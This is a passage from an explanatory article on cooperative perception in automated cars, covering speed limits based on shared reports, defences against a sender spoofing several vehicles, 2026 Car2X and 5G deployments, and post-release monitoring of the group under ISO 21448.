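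Suppose a parked van limits the ego vehicle's view to 15 metres. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance from about 39 km/h. An oncoming car reports that the road behind the van is clear, so the ego vehicle passes at 50 km/h, where it needs 23 metres to stop. If the connection then drops and a child runs out, the ego vehicle can't stop in time. The group's reports should therefore be allowed to lower the ego vehicle's speed, but not to raise it above what its own sensors justify.

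A builder who wants the extra speed has to treat the radio link and the other car as safety-critical parts and test them accordingly. The ego vehicle also shouldn't discard received objects as soon as messages stop. If the last report placed a pedestrian behind the van, the ego vehicle should treat that space as unknown until its own sensors can see it.

### One attacker posing as many cars

A dishonest sender can report a pedestrian who isn't there, and can do more damage by using several pseudonyms at once to pose as several cars. If one camera car's report multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 18, reports from three invented cars multiply them by 5,832. Digital signatures show that a message comes from a registered device, but not that the report is true.

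To limit the damage an attacker can do, the ego vehicle can give a sender a separate vote only if the ego vehicle's own sensors find a vehicle at the claimed position. It can count all other senders together as one vote. Letting the group add objects but not remove them also helps, because an attacker who can only add objects can make the car brake, whereas one who can remove them can make it hit somebody.

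### What is on the road in late 2026

Some mass-produced cars already give drivers warnings received by radio. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*, published in October 2025, reports that more than two million cars have been built for Europe with Car2X, which sends radio messages directly between vehicles and roadside equipment. It informs drivers of traffic jams, accidents, roadworks and approaching emergency vehicles. Neacsu, in *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*, gives the example of a broken-down car beyond a blind curve. These warnings mostly provide coverage, and the driver decides what to do.

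Sharing detected objects with another car's software is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, the supplier Aptiv presented a proof of concept in which one car sends its radar and camera detections over a 5G network to another car, whose software treats them as input from a virtual sensor. Aptiv says the link is fast enough for automatic emergency braking. 5GAA (2026), an association of carmakers and telecommunications firms, lists shared radar data among its demonstrations. Neither announces a production car that brakes in response to another car's detections.

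Aptiv also says that cars from different manufacturers can share data without anyone validating each pairing. That may be true of the data format and the connection, but joint errors depend on which two perception stacks are paired, so each pairing has to be validated for them.

Roadside equipment is spreading as well. In a June 2026 press release from Commsignia, which sells such equipment, a Utah transport official describes intelligent sensors at junctions, and Ohio is preparing a statewide plan for connected vehicles. Commsignia's new platform merges data from cameras, lidars and cars into what the company calls a single validated "ground truth". A tester shouldn't use such a merged picture as the truth in a joint-error table, because any error its sources share would also be in the merged picture and so wouldn't be counted.

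### Checking the group after release

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and to check whether the estimate of risk at release still holds. For a group, this means continuing to log each car's judgement separately from the merged one. If storage is limited, the manufacturer needs to keep a random sample of the cases in which the cars agreed, as well as the cases in which they disagreed, because cars that make the same error agree with each other.

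Software updates are the main reason to keep measuring. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly, so earlier results may no longer apply. If three makers each update their stacks four times a year, one stack changes every month on average, so taking six months to collect three million encounters is far too slow. The manufacturer can keep a fixed set of difficult recordings, including every joint failure so far, and test each new release on it before granting that release the same privileges as the old one.

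The manufacturer should also decide in advance when to withdraw those privileges. Cars A and B failed together 50 times in 10,000 encounters. If they fail together 75 times in the next 10,000, in a similar mix of scenes, chance alone would produce that many joint failures less than once in a thousand such periods. The manufacturer could then stop letting the group overrule anything until the manufacturer finds the cause, while still accepting added objects and warnings.

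Some changes happen too quickly for this kind of review. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) proposes that a vehicle combine several separate clues into a running estimate of how reliable a roadside unit's information is. An ego vehicle could use this kind of estimate to downgrade a sender within seconds, for example if it drives past a spot where the sender reported a parked car and finds nothing there. It would have to apply the downgrade to every car known to run the same software as the sender.
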